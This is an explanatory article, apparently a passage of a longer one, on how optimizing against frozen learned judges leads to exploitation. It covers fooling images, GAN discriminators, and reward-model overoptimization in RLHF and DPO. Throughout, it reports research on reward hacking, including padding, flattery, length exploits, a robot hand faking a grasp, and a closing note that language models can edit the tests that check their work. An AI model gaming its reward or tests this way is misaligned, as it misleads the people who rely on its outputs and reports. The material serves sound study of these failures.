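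Progress on that CIFAR-10 test has been slow. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record accuracy from 71% to 74% in 2024, and they predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% as models and datasets grew. In a small test, people scored about 90% on pictures altered to fool the best model, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer matched their original labels. Reaching 90% with the methods of 2024 would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips.

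These results bear on a 2018 disagreement recounted in the blog post *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky expected learned judges to keep strange errors that a powerful search could find, and thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work against perturbations, given enough data and a large enough network. The post takes Gaziv and colleagues' experiment as a sign that the errors may be fixable.

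For small changes to photographs, the predicted ceiling is near human accuracy, which fits Christiano's guess, but the estimated compute needed to reach it is far more than anyone could devote to tiny pictures. For unrestricted searches, Salvatore and colleagues' results are closer to what Yudkowsky expected. A reply to the post adds that adversarial training needs a defined set of attacks and correct labels for the altered inputs. The assumption that a nearby picture keeps its label is wrong for about a tenth of the attacked pictures in Bartoldson and colleagues' test. For pictures farther from any photograph, a person would have to supply the label.

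## Why is the judge in a generative adversarial network not fooled in the same way?

The generator in a GAN fools the discriminator all the time, but each trick works only briefly. Every image the generator makes is labeled "generated" during training, so the discriminator gets correct labels even for images unlike any photograph. It usually learns to correct a mistake before the generator can exploit it much. When researchers stopped updating a discriminator and kept training the generator, the generator collapsed.

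### The game between the two networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture, G(z). The discriminator D takes a picture and outputs the probability that it is real. Both networks train on one quantity, which D tries to maximize and G tries to minimize:

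min over G, max over D of [ average over real pictures of log D(x) + average over z of log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

D raises this quantity by giving real pictures high scores and generated ones low scores. G affects only the second term, which it lowers by making pictures that D scores as real. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Draw a batch of real pictures and generate a batch of new ones.
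2. Adjust D's weights slightly to separate the two batches better. Some versions repeat these first two steps several times.
3. Generate another batch and adjust G's weights slightly to make D's mistakes more likely. The gradient passes back through D to the pictures, and from there to G's weights.

Suppose G stays fixed while D learns perfectly. If a picture x has probability p_data(x) among real pictures and p_g(x) among generated ones, it contributes p_data(x) × log D(x) + p_g(x) × log(1 − D(x)) to the total. This is largest when

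D(x) = p_data(x) / [p_data(x) + p_g(x)]

A picture three times as common among real pictures as among generated ones therefore scores 75%. With this ideal discriminator, the total equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. This measure is related to KL divergence and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The generator therefore does best by matching the real distribution exactly, and the discriminator then gives every picture 50%.

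The formula has the same form as the earlier calculation for lions and libraries, but one class is now the generator's own output. Once the generator starts making static, static is common in that class and almost absent from the other, so the discriminator's score for it should fall to nearly zero.

The formula gives 0/0 for a picture that neither source ever produces, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator doesn't need to be defined there. So even an ideal discriminator could give static a high score, as long as the generator never produces it.

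### How training removes a weakness

Suppose a GAN is learning to draw faces, and its discriminator gives high scores to a faint checkerboard texture on the skin. No real photograph has this texture, and no generated picture has had it yet, so training has not corrected the error.

The generator's gradient now points toward the texture, and after some steps a fifth of the generated pictures have it. The discriminator's next batches therefore contain the texture only in generated pictures, so its updates push the score for the texture toward 0 / (0 + 0.2) = 0. The generator's gradient then points away from the texture, and the generator's next steps remove it.

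When the generator finds a texture that wrongly gets a high score from the discriminator, the images it produces become training examples that correct the error, so nobody has to notice the problem. A frozen classifier would keep giving the texture high scores, and the search would keep strengthening it.

### What keeps the networks in step

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the generator changes only slightly each time. Practical training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the usual conditions for global convergence fail when both players are neural networks, and the standard training methods are practical methods rather than exact solvers.

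The discriminator needs frequent updates to keep up, but if it gets far ahead, the generator may learn almost nothing. When the discriminator gives generated pictures a 0.1% chance of being real, a small change in its raw score changes log(1 − D) by only 0.001 times as much. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed having the generator maximize log D instead, which at the same point changes by 0.999 times as much as the raw score.

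The discriminator also needs a good supply of real examples, since it can memorize a limited set. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) tested BigGAN's discriminators on ImageNet pictures and found that they were more than 98% accurate on training photographs but only 50–55% accurate on held-out photographs, which is about as good as guessing. Brock and colleagues argue that this suits the discriminator's role, which is to give the generator a useful signal and not to generalize. The generator did learn to make realistic pictures, but that doesn't show that the final discriminator can judge new ones.

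Even with good examples, the two networks can chase each other in circles. Suppose 1% of real faces wear sunglasses. The table shows the ideal scores from a discriminator that looks only at whether a face has them:

| Generated faces with sunglasses | Score with sunglasses | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 49.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 66.4% |

If the generator never draws sunglasses, adding them raises its score. A generator that changes too fast might overshoot and put them in 50% of its images. Sunglasses would then score badly, so it would drop them altogether and start again. With smaller steps, it can settle near 1%.

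Mode collapse is a more severe failure in which the generator makes only a few kinds of picture. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that it can happen when the generator trains too much between discriminator updates. Each picture may look realistic, and a discriminator that scores one picture at a time can penalize the repetition only by learning that a particular picture has become too common. Some of Brock and colleagues' models produced only one or two different pictures for certain classes but generated the other classes normally.

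### What happens when the discriminator stops learning

If the discriminator D is fixed, the generator's ideal strategy is to make only the picture or pictures that D scores highest. The game then becomes a search for a fooling image that adjusts the generator's weights instead of the pixels directly. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) includes a lemma about this case.

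Brock and colleagues ran this experiment on BigGAN. Training eventually broke down by itself in their large models. At a point before that happened, they froze one network and continued training the other. When they froze the generator, the discriminator stayed stable and its loss fell slowly toward zero. When they froze the discriminator, the generator collapsed immediately, and the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300. BigGAN's loss grows when the discriminator gives generated pictures higher raw scores, so the frozen discriminator was rating them as real with very high confidence.

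These models were already becoming unstable, but freezing the discriminator made them collapse immediately, while freezing the generator did not. Slowing the discriminator's learning without slowing the generator's also caused immediate collapse. Giving the discriminator extra training steps either changed nothing or delayed the collapse while severely impairing training. An up-to-date judge therefore seems necessary for stable training, but not sufficient.

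### Why retraining in separate rounds can fail

Nguyen and colleagues trained fifteen digit classifiers in succession, and new searches could still fool the last one. Each search ran to completion before the next network trained on its results, so corrections came later than in a GAN. Each new network could have new weaknesses anywhere in image space, and the next search could find them.

A GAN's generator instead continues from where it was and changes only slightly between updates to the discriminator, so the discriminator only has to be right about the pictures the generator makes now and those it could make after a small step. That is much easier than being right about every possible picture. The tests also differ, because Nguyen and colleagues asked whether a fresh search could fool the final classifier, while a GAN's users normally ask whether the generator's pictures look good. BigGAN's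 collapse suggests that a fresh search would fool a discriminator too.

In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated “knowledge gaps”*, Pathak and Dufour (2023) combined the two methods. They trained several GANs, then trained separate classifiers to recognize the GANs' pictures. They froze those classifiers and trained new GANs to fool both a frozen classifier and their own discriminator, repeating the process over several rounds.

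A small GAN that drew handwritten digits fooled a frozen classifier only when that classifier had a large weight in the generator's loss, and even then it could not fool a similar classifier that was not used to train the generator. As the weight increased, the digits deteriorated and finally collapsed. At the highest setting, the frozen classifier counted a million times as much as the discriminator, so the generator was barely influenced by the only judge that was still being updated.

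StyleGAN2, a much stronger GAN trained on faces, needed only a tiny weight on the frozen classifier to quickly learn to fool it, with no loss of picture quality. It often fooled other classifiers of the same design too. The new pictures had different flaws, which the next round's classifiers learned to detect. The updated discriminator kept the faces realistic while the generator exploited the frozen classifier. But the discriminators had missed flaws that a separate classifier could learn to find with high accuracy, so the generator's pictures still did not perfectly match real photographs.

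### Early experiments with learned rewards in games

Reward learning ran into the problem of frozen judges before people applied it to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the score. People compared pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's behavior and chose the better one. A network learned to predict reward from these choices while the agent trained on its predictions, and people kept comparing new clips of the agent's latest behavior.

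In one variation, the researchers used only comparisons collected at the start of training, and the agent performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies of the same repeated moves. The reward predictor had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably held much more information about losing points than about scoring them.

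In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested a frozen reward model more directly. Their agents learned nine Atari games from expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them simulated from the real game score. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent with it from scratch.

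The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply while the real score fell, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model.

These reward models were good enough to have already guided successful agents. Like a discriminator, each had been corrected on one agent's behavior as that agent learned, but a new agent could reach situations those corrections had not covered. When feedback continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw the real score fall temporarily in some runs while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. They found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when feedback had stopped.

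### Collecting new preferences for language models

Developers of language models can repeat the whole RLHF process with new preferences about the latest policy's responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much this helps over four rounds. They simulated the human labels with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the main reward models had 70 million.

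In the first round, the gold reward fell steeply once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances in the runs that restarted the policy from the original model each round. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

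The results depended heavily on what the researchers carried over from one round to the next. Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far worked better than using only the newest ones. Restarting the policy from the original model was the most reliable choice, because a policy that continued from the previous round could inherit its flaws. Once such a policy had overoptimized badly, it often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. This is another difference from the ideal GAN, in which the generator can always unlearn a trick once the discriminator detects it.

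### Updating the judge and the policy together

Some recent methods for training language models update the judge frequently, as a GAN does. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained smaller models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its written answers. A discriminator learned to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and its score served as the student's reward. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the student began exploiting it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word pieces) that looked little like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

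*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) traced a similar failure to response length. Its discriminator was a simple formula based on eight properties of a response, including length, helpfulness and harmlessness. It learned to separate answers written by GPT-5.1 from those of a small Qwen model that had first been trained directly on the GPT-5.1 answers. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, but the frozen discriminator still scored longer responses higher, and the policy's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480.

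By then, the frozen discriminator rated a demonstration as more genuine than one of the policy's responses only about 8% of the time. With regular updates, the average length stayed near 648 tokens, and the discriminator rated the demonstration higher 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected when it can't tell the two apart.

The researchers then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare the trained policies' answers with those of the original Qwen model. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained policies won, leaving out ties:

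| Properties the discriminator could use | Frozen discriminator | Updated discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| All except length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The policy had a win rate of 79.0% before this stage, so training against the frozen discriminator with all eight properties made it considerably worse. When length was left out, freezing the discriminator made almost no difference. Updating the discriminator therefore helped mainly by closing one loophole, which the researchers could also close by removing length because they knew it was the problem. A discriminator that is a large neural network can have many loopholes that nobody has identified, so regular updates may matter more for it.

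Joint training has the same balancing problems as a GAN. Chi and colleagues got worse results when they skipped an initial training period for either network. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which combines a discriminator trained on human answers with an automatic checker, trains the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps. It also trains the discriminator on stored recent responses, because discriminators in such games often stop detecting old exploits, which lets the policy return to them.

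A system for live musical accompaniment has the opposite safeguard, which stops the discriminator from getting so far ahead that the policy can no longer learn from it. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) pauses the discriminator's updates unless the policy's average reward from it exceeds a threshold. If all the outputs had the same score, the threshold would correspond to the discriminator giving each one a 63% chance of being real music.

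A judge can also improve without imitating examples. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) used an automatic checker to update a reward model for mathematics during training. In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers the checker accepted were correct, but it missed 37% of all correct answers, often because of unusual formatting. The method therefore relies on the checker only when it accepts an answer. Another language model rewrites that answer to make it wrong, and the reward model learns to score the correct version higher. The whole method raised average accuracy by only about half a percentage point for one small model.

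*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct the reward during training. A language model periodically reads the policy's recent responses and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A second judge applies those penalties to every response. In counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and the benchmark results improved. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, so one round of retraining had not removed the problem.

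### What a discriminator cannot teach

A discriminator gives higher scores to outputs that resemble its examples, even when something different would be better. Suppose a policy writes a proof more elegant than any that human writers produce. Then p_data is zero for that proof, and the ideal discriminator scores it zero, the same as nonsense. If training reaches its ideal end point, every output the policy makes scores 50%, so a better answer scores no higher than a typical one.

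Chi and colleagues' largest student scored 52.1 on the main test, slightly above its teacher's 51.7, with GPT-4o as the grader. This seems to contradict the limit, but the gap is small, and they chose which saved version of the student to report partly by its GPT-4o score. A student can also beat its teacher's average without exceeding the teacher's best work, by producing the teacher's good answers more consistently. In a toy experiment, the same method did concentrate on a few of the teacher's outputs instead of covering them all.

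Human preferences can reward outputs that are better than any example, because a person can recognize an improvement without being able to produce it. Ibarz and colleagues' agents reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro, which they could not have done by imitating their human demonstrator, even perfectly. But collecting preferences is slow. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that preferences supply only a few hundred bits of information per hour.

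The training program can label pictures for a GAN's discriminator automatically, because it generated the fake ones itself. The BigGAN versions with the largest batches used 2,048 real pictures in each discriminator update and made two such updates for every generator step. At four seconds per picture, a person would need more than two hours to label the real pictures for one update. Comparing two long answers from a language model takes a person much longer than watching two short clips.

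Developers can get labels faster by asking another model, but that model is also a learned judge with its own errors, and it is usually frozen. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other may end up with a less visible form of reward hacking. In a GAN, the real photographs help prevent this because they don't change with either network. A reward model needs a comparable source of correct answers, supplied as fast as the policy changes. For qualities that only people can judge, the speed at which they can give their opinions limits that supply.

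## Does optimizing a language model against a learned reward follow the same pattern?

Yes, the general pattern is the same. As researchers optimize a language model harder against a frozen reward model, the proxy score keeps rising, while the quality it is meant to measure rises at first and then falls. Most searches for fooling images had no such early improvement, since the pictures were unrecognizable throughout. A larger reward model or more preference data makes the improvement bigger and the fall gentler. However, nearly all of the measurements use another model in place of human raters.

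### Measuring true quality with a second model

Gao and colleagues wanted to plot true quality against the strength of optimization, but collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. They let a large reward model stand in for people. This gold reward model has 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Its score, the gold reward, served as the intended standard. The experiment had four steps:

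1. A GPT-3 model, already fine-tuned on human-written answers, writes pairs of responses to prompts.
2. The gold reward model scores both responses, and the higher-scoring one counts as preferred.
3. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these preferences.
4. They optimize against the proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and check the results with the gold reward model.

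The researchers made 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1.

With both methods, the average gold reward rose, peaked and then declined while the proxy score continued to climb.

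### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold reward R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

α reflects how much the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and on the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

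The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward equals βd.

Best-of-1,000 is about 5.9 nats from the starting policy, so d is about 2.4. It is past the peak if α is less than about 4.9 times β. The paper plots the coefficients without listing their values, so the following example uses invented ones, α = 0.6 and β = 0.15:

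| Responses to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | d | Predicted gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| 147 (the peak) | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.40 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 responses works about as well as choosing from 4. The predicted gain declines slowly because d grows only with the square root of log n, and it doesn't return to zero until n reaches about 24 million.

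For reinforcement learning, suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. The peak is then at d = 7.4, or about 55 nats, with a gold reward of 0.74. The peak's position is very sensitive to the coefficients because their ratio is in an exponent. If β were 10% smaller, the peak would move to about 106 nats. The same change in the best-of-n example would move the peak only from 4.0 nats to 4.9. Even a good fit may therefore give only a rough idea of when to stop reinforcement learning.

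KL divergence also can't be used to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it, because it changes the policy repeatedly and some of those changes affect neither the proxy score nor the gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

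Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal error, since simple regressional error would not cause one. They suggest reading the β term as the extremal part and the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score as the regressional part. When a reader of their summary on the forum LessWrong doubted that the effects separate neatly, Gao and colleagues replied that some regressional error can be separated cleanly but the rest is "a bit blurry".

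### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β with both methods. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger reward model came from the smaller β. The coefficients followed the logarithm of the parameter count closely enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak gold reward for a reward model of a given size.

More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the trends were less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than random guessing. Repeating the same data hardly helped. Training four times on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 on held-out comparisons, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

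Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy score and gold reward was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

At a given distance from the starting policy, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold reward. It acted like early stopping, because it only limited how far the policy moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, already slows the policy's drift by limiting how far it moves in each update. The finding is also not a general rule, since in Liu and colleagues' experiment with an image generator, the penalty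 preserved picture quality at the same reward.

The reinforcement learning formula also predicts the effect of training in several rounds with a new reward model each time. If α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold reward by βd log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. This roughly agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that most methods improved little after the third round.

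### What the selected answers look like

Gao and colleagues give sample best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy reward model used to choose the answers had 12 million parameters.

| Responses to choose from | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
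| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets in water and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appeared among the first ten responses, and a wider search replaced it with wrong ones. One of these, a tornado, begins "A tornado is usually a swirling cloud of swirling air", which sounds like an encyclopedia entry but doesn't answer the riddle. The result on a single question is much noisier than the average over many, and here the gold reward recovers at the end. But the gold reward model scores the pothole above the sponge, which is the right answer, so its scores are wrong on this question.

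A reward can also change a deployed model's habits. In 2026, OpenAI investigated why its chat models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. As Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* explains, one reward signal scored answers with such words higher than otherwise similar answers. The signal came from training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the other responses had.

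The habit also spread to responses outside that personality, and OpenAI noted that later training can reinforce such a habit when developers train on a model's outputs. *Where the goblins came from* describes how OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. The failure was mild, since an irrelevant mention of goblins rarely ruins an answer, but it shows that removing a faulty reward may come too late for models already in training.

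### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preferences without first training a reward model. It uses the same formula for the best KL-penalized policy that links reward training to classifier guidance, but solves it for the reward. Let λ be the strength of the KL penalty, π the policy and π₀ the starting model. Up to a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt, the reward is λ × log(π(x)/π₀(x)). Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives

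chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−λm))

where m = log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)), which measures how much training has favored A over B. DPO adjusts the policy until these chances fit the recorded preferences. To predict that people prefer A 73% of the time, λm must equal 1. The odds of A against B must therefore grow by a factor of 7.4 if λ is 0.5, and by about 22,000 if λ is 0.1. A weaker penalty lets the policy move much further.

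Overoptimization can also occur with DPO, even though DPO in its basic form never generates new responses for a judge to score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, the models won more often at first and then less often. Many of the runs with weak penalties were at their best after only a quarter of the training data.

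The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form they had used for best-of-n. The results therefore support the general shape of the curve without showing which formula is right.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to preference data that don't determine how likely unrated answers should be. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the starting model gives A and B equal probability. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rates C. The DPO formula fits these preferences best when A and B stay equally likely, however likely C is. A policy that gives the answers probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fits exactly as well as one that gives them 1%, 1% and 98%. In a toy experiment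 with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data. Similarly, AlexNet's training photographs did little to determine its scores for static.

### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization. Later results make that doubtful. In the DPO experiments, how accurately a model's implied reward ranked responses hardly predicted the quality of its summaries.

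In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested judges that are language models themselves. Some wrote out their reasoning before choosing the better of two short stories, and others gave only a verdict. The researchers used a form of DPO in which the judge repeatedly compares new stories from the current policy. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters supplied the training labels and rated the results.

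The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on stories written by people, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in 7 of 8 matched comparisons. Training against one reasoning judge raised the policy's rating to 803, but the rating then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold judge would prefer the best version to the last one about 85% of the time. An untrained version of the same reasoning judge, which agreed with the gold judge only 60% of the time, produced a policy that finished at 542. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the worse results.

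These experiments also complicate two of Gao and colleagues' findings. Under a reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when training ended. Larger policies may exploit a judge sooner, although training steps and KL divergence are different measures of optimization. In a separate test with a verdict-only judge, the policy with the weakest KL penalty got the highest gold rating. It had apparently not yet reached the point where further optimization does harm.

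### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad and colleagues asked how far to optimize when the amount of preference data is limited. Their upper limit on the average gain, described earlier, depends on the KL divergence allowed, K, and the number of comparisons, M. They also prove that a suitable set of comparisons allows a gain within a factor of about 1.4 of that limit when both K and the number of relevant comparisons are large. The achievable gain thus grows roughly as

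√(min{log M, K})

The researchers tested the part of this formula that concerns data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. They then used each trained proxy for best-of-n selection on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

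The peak gold reward followed √(log M) closely. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. It also fitted well with noisy labels, although log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. The fit remained good when the researchers reweighted the sampled responses to imitate KL-penalized training instead of using best-of-n. The data clearly show strongly diminishing returns, but they favor √(log M) over log M only for the larger proxies.

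The result suggests stopping optimization at a KL divergence of about log(pM), where p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt and M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit by about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n with a large n, the KL divergence is about ln n − 1, so the number of responses to choose from should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

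The rule is much less useful for setting an exact limit, because nobody has measured p. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 12.6 nats if all the responses are relevant and 8.0 if 1% are. For best-of-n, these limits correspond to about 815,000 and 8,200 responses.

The theory also explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. In the proof, the proxy score is the expected true reward given all the comparisons. This expectation already accounts for uncertainty, so the optimizer's curse doesn't apply and the average true reward of the chosen responses equals their average score. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models that don't meet this ideal, for example because they are overconfident about unfamiliar responses. Heavy-tailed errors are another possible cause, though Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them.

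### The gold standard is also a model

A gold reward model can share the proxy's errors. If both overrate encyclopedia-like answers, optimization will raise both scores, and the experiment will record an improvement. Image classifiers trained on the same photographs shared many such errors. In the conference version of their paper, Gao and colleagues say that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Some of the apparent benefit of larger reward models could therefore be an artifact of the measurement.

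The gold reward also doesn't measure the gap between human labels and what people really want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A gold model trained on that feedback would have given this behavior a high reward.

In the more recent story-writing experiment, the gold judge agreed with the ranking implied by Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but nobody compared its judgments with people's on the stories the policies wrote. In one of the successful runs, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated version had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition across the whole set. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the two kinds of trained policy, it picked stories from the verdict-only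 policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

People didn't rate the optimized outputs in any of these four experiments. Rafailov and colleagues mention other researchers' user studies of overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues say that people had often observed the effect before anyone measured it carefully. The best check that doesn't depend on a learned gold standard is Ibarz and colleagues' work on Atari games, where the real score fell while the predicted reward rose. The rise and fall is therefore probably real, but human raters might see quality start to fall well before the measured peak.

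## How does a language model exploiting its reward differ from a search over pixels?

A search over pixels can exploit almost any error in its judge, while a language model in training mostly finds errors that readable text can trigger and that work on many prompts. The usual result is therefore a bad habit, such as padding or flattery, rather than gibberish. These habits can be harder to notice than an image of static because they may also mislead the people whose preferences trained the judge. Unlike a search over pixels, a language model can also learn what graders tend to reward, or edit the tests that check its work.

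### Scores without the judge's gradient

Gradient ascent on pixels uses the internals of the judge, an image classifier, so one backward pass computes how the score depends on every number in the picture. Someone who could see only the score would have to change the numbers one at a time to learn the same thing, which would take 196,608 more runs of the classifier for a 256 by 256 color picture.

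Reinforcement learning for language models usually relies on the score alone. The basic rule for adjusting the policy's weights is

gradient of the average reward = average of [ r(x) × ∇ log π(x) ]

Here x is a response the policy generated, π(x) is its probability, r(x) is its reward, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The judge contributes only the number r(x). The update makes high-scoring responses more likely but contains no information about which word to change to raise the score further.

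A common reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four responses score 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, so the update makes the response that scored 5 more likely and the others less likely. If all four score 5, they all match the average, so the update doesn't make any of them more or less likely.

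The missing gradient weakens the comparison only a little, because a search can make up for it with more attempts. The evolutionary searches of 2014 used only scores, as did the later method that changed one pixel at a time, and both found meaningless pictures with near-certain labels.

### Starting from fluent text

A search over pixels can start from noise, but a policy starts as a model of ordinary language, so it has to move very far to produce nonsense. Suppose the starting model gives each token in a 20-token string of gibberish a probability of 1 in 100,000. Always writing that string would put the policy 230 nats from its starting point. Now suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's responses open by praising the question. Always opening that way would put the policy only 6.9 nats away. With a KL penalty of 0.1 points per nat, the policy would lose 23 points of reward for the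 gibberish and 0.7 for the praise.

Even without a penalty, the policy would almost never write the gibberish by chance, so training would never reward it. But direct search over text can find meaningless strings that learned judges score highly, the subject of *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026). Reward models therefore share the image classifier's weakness, and policies usually stay readable because they start out writing readable text.

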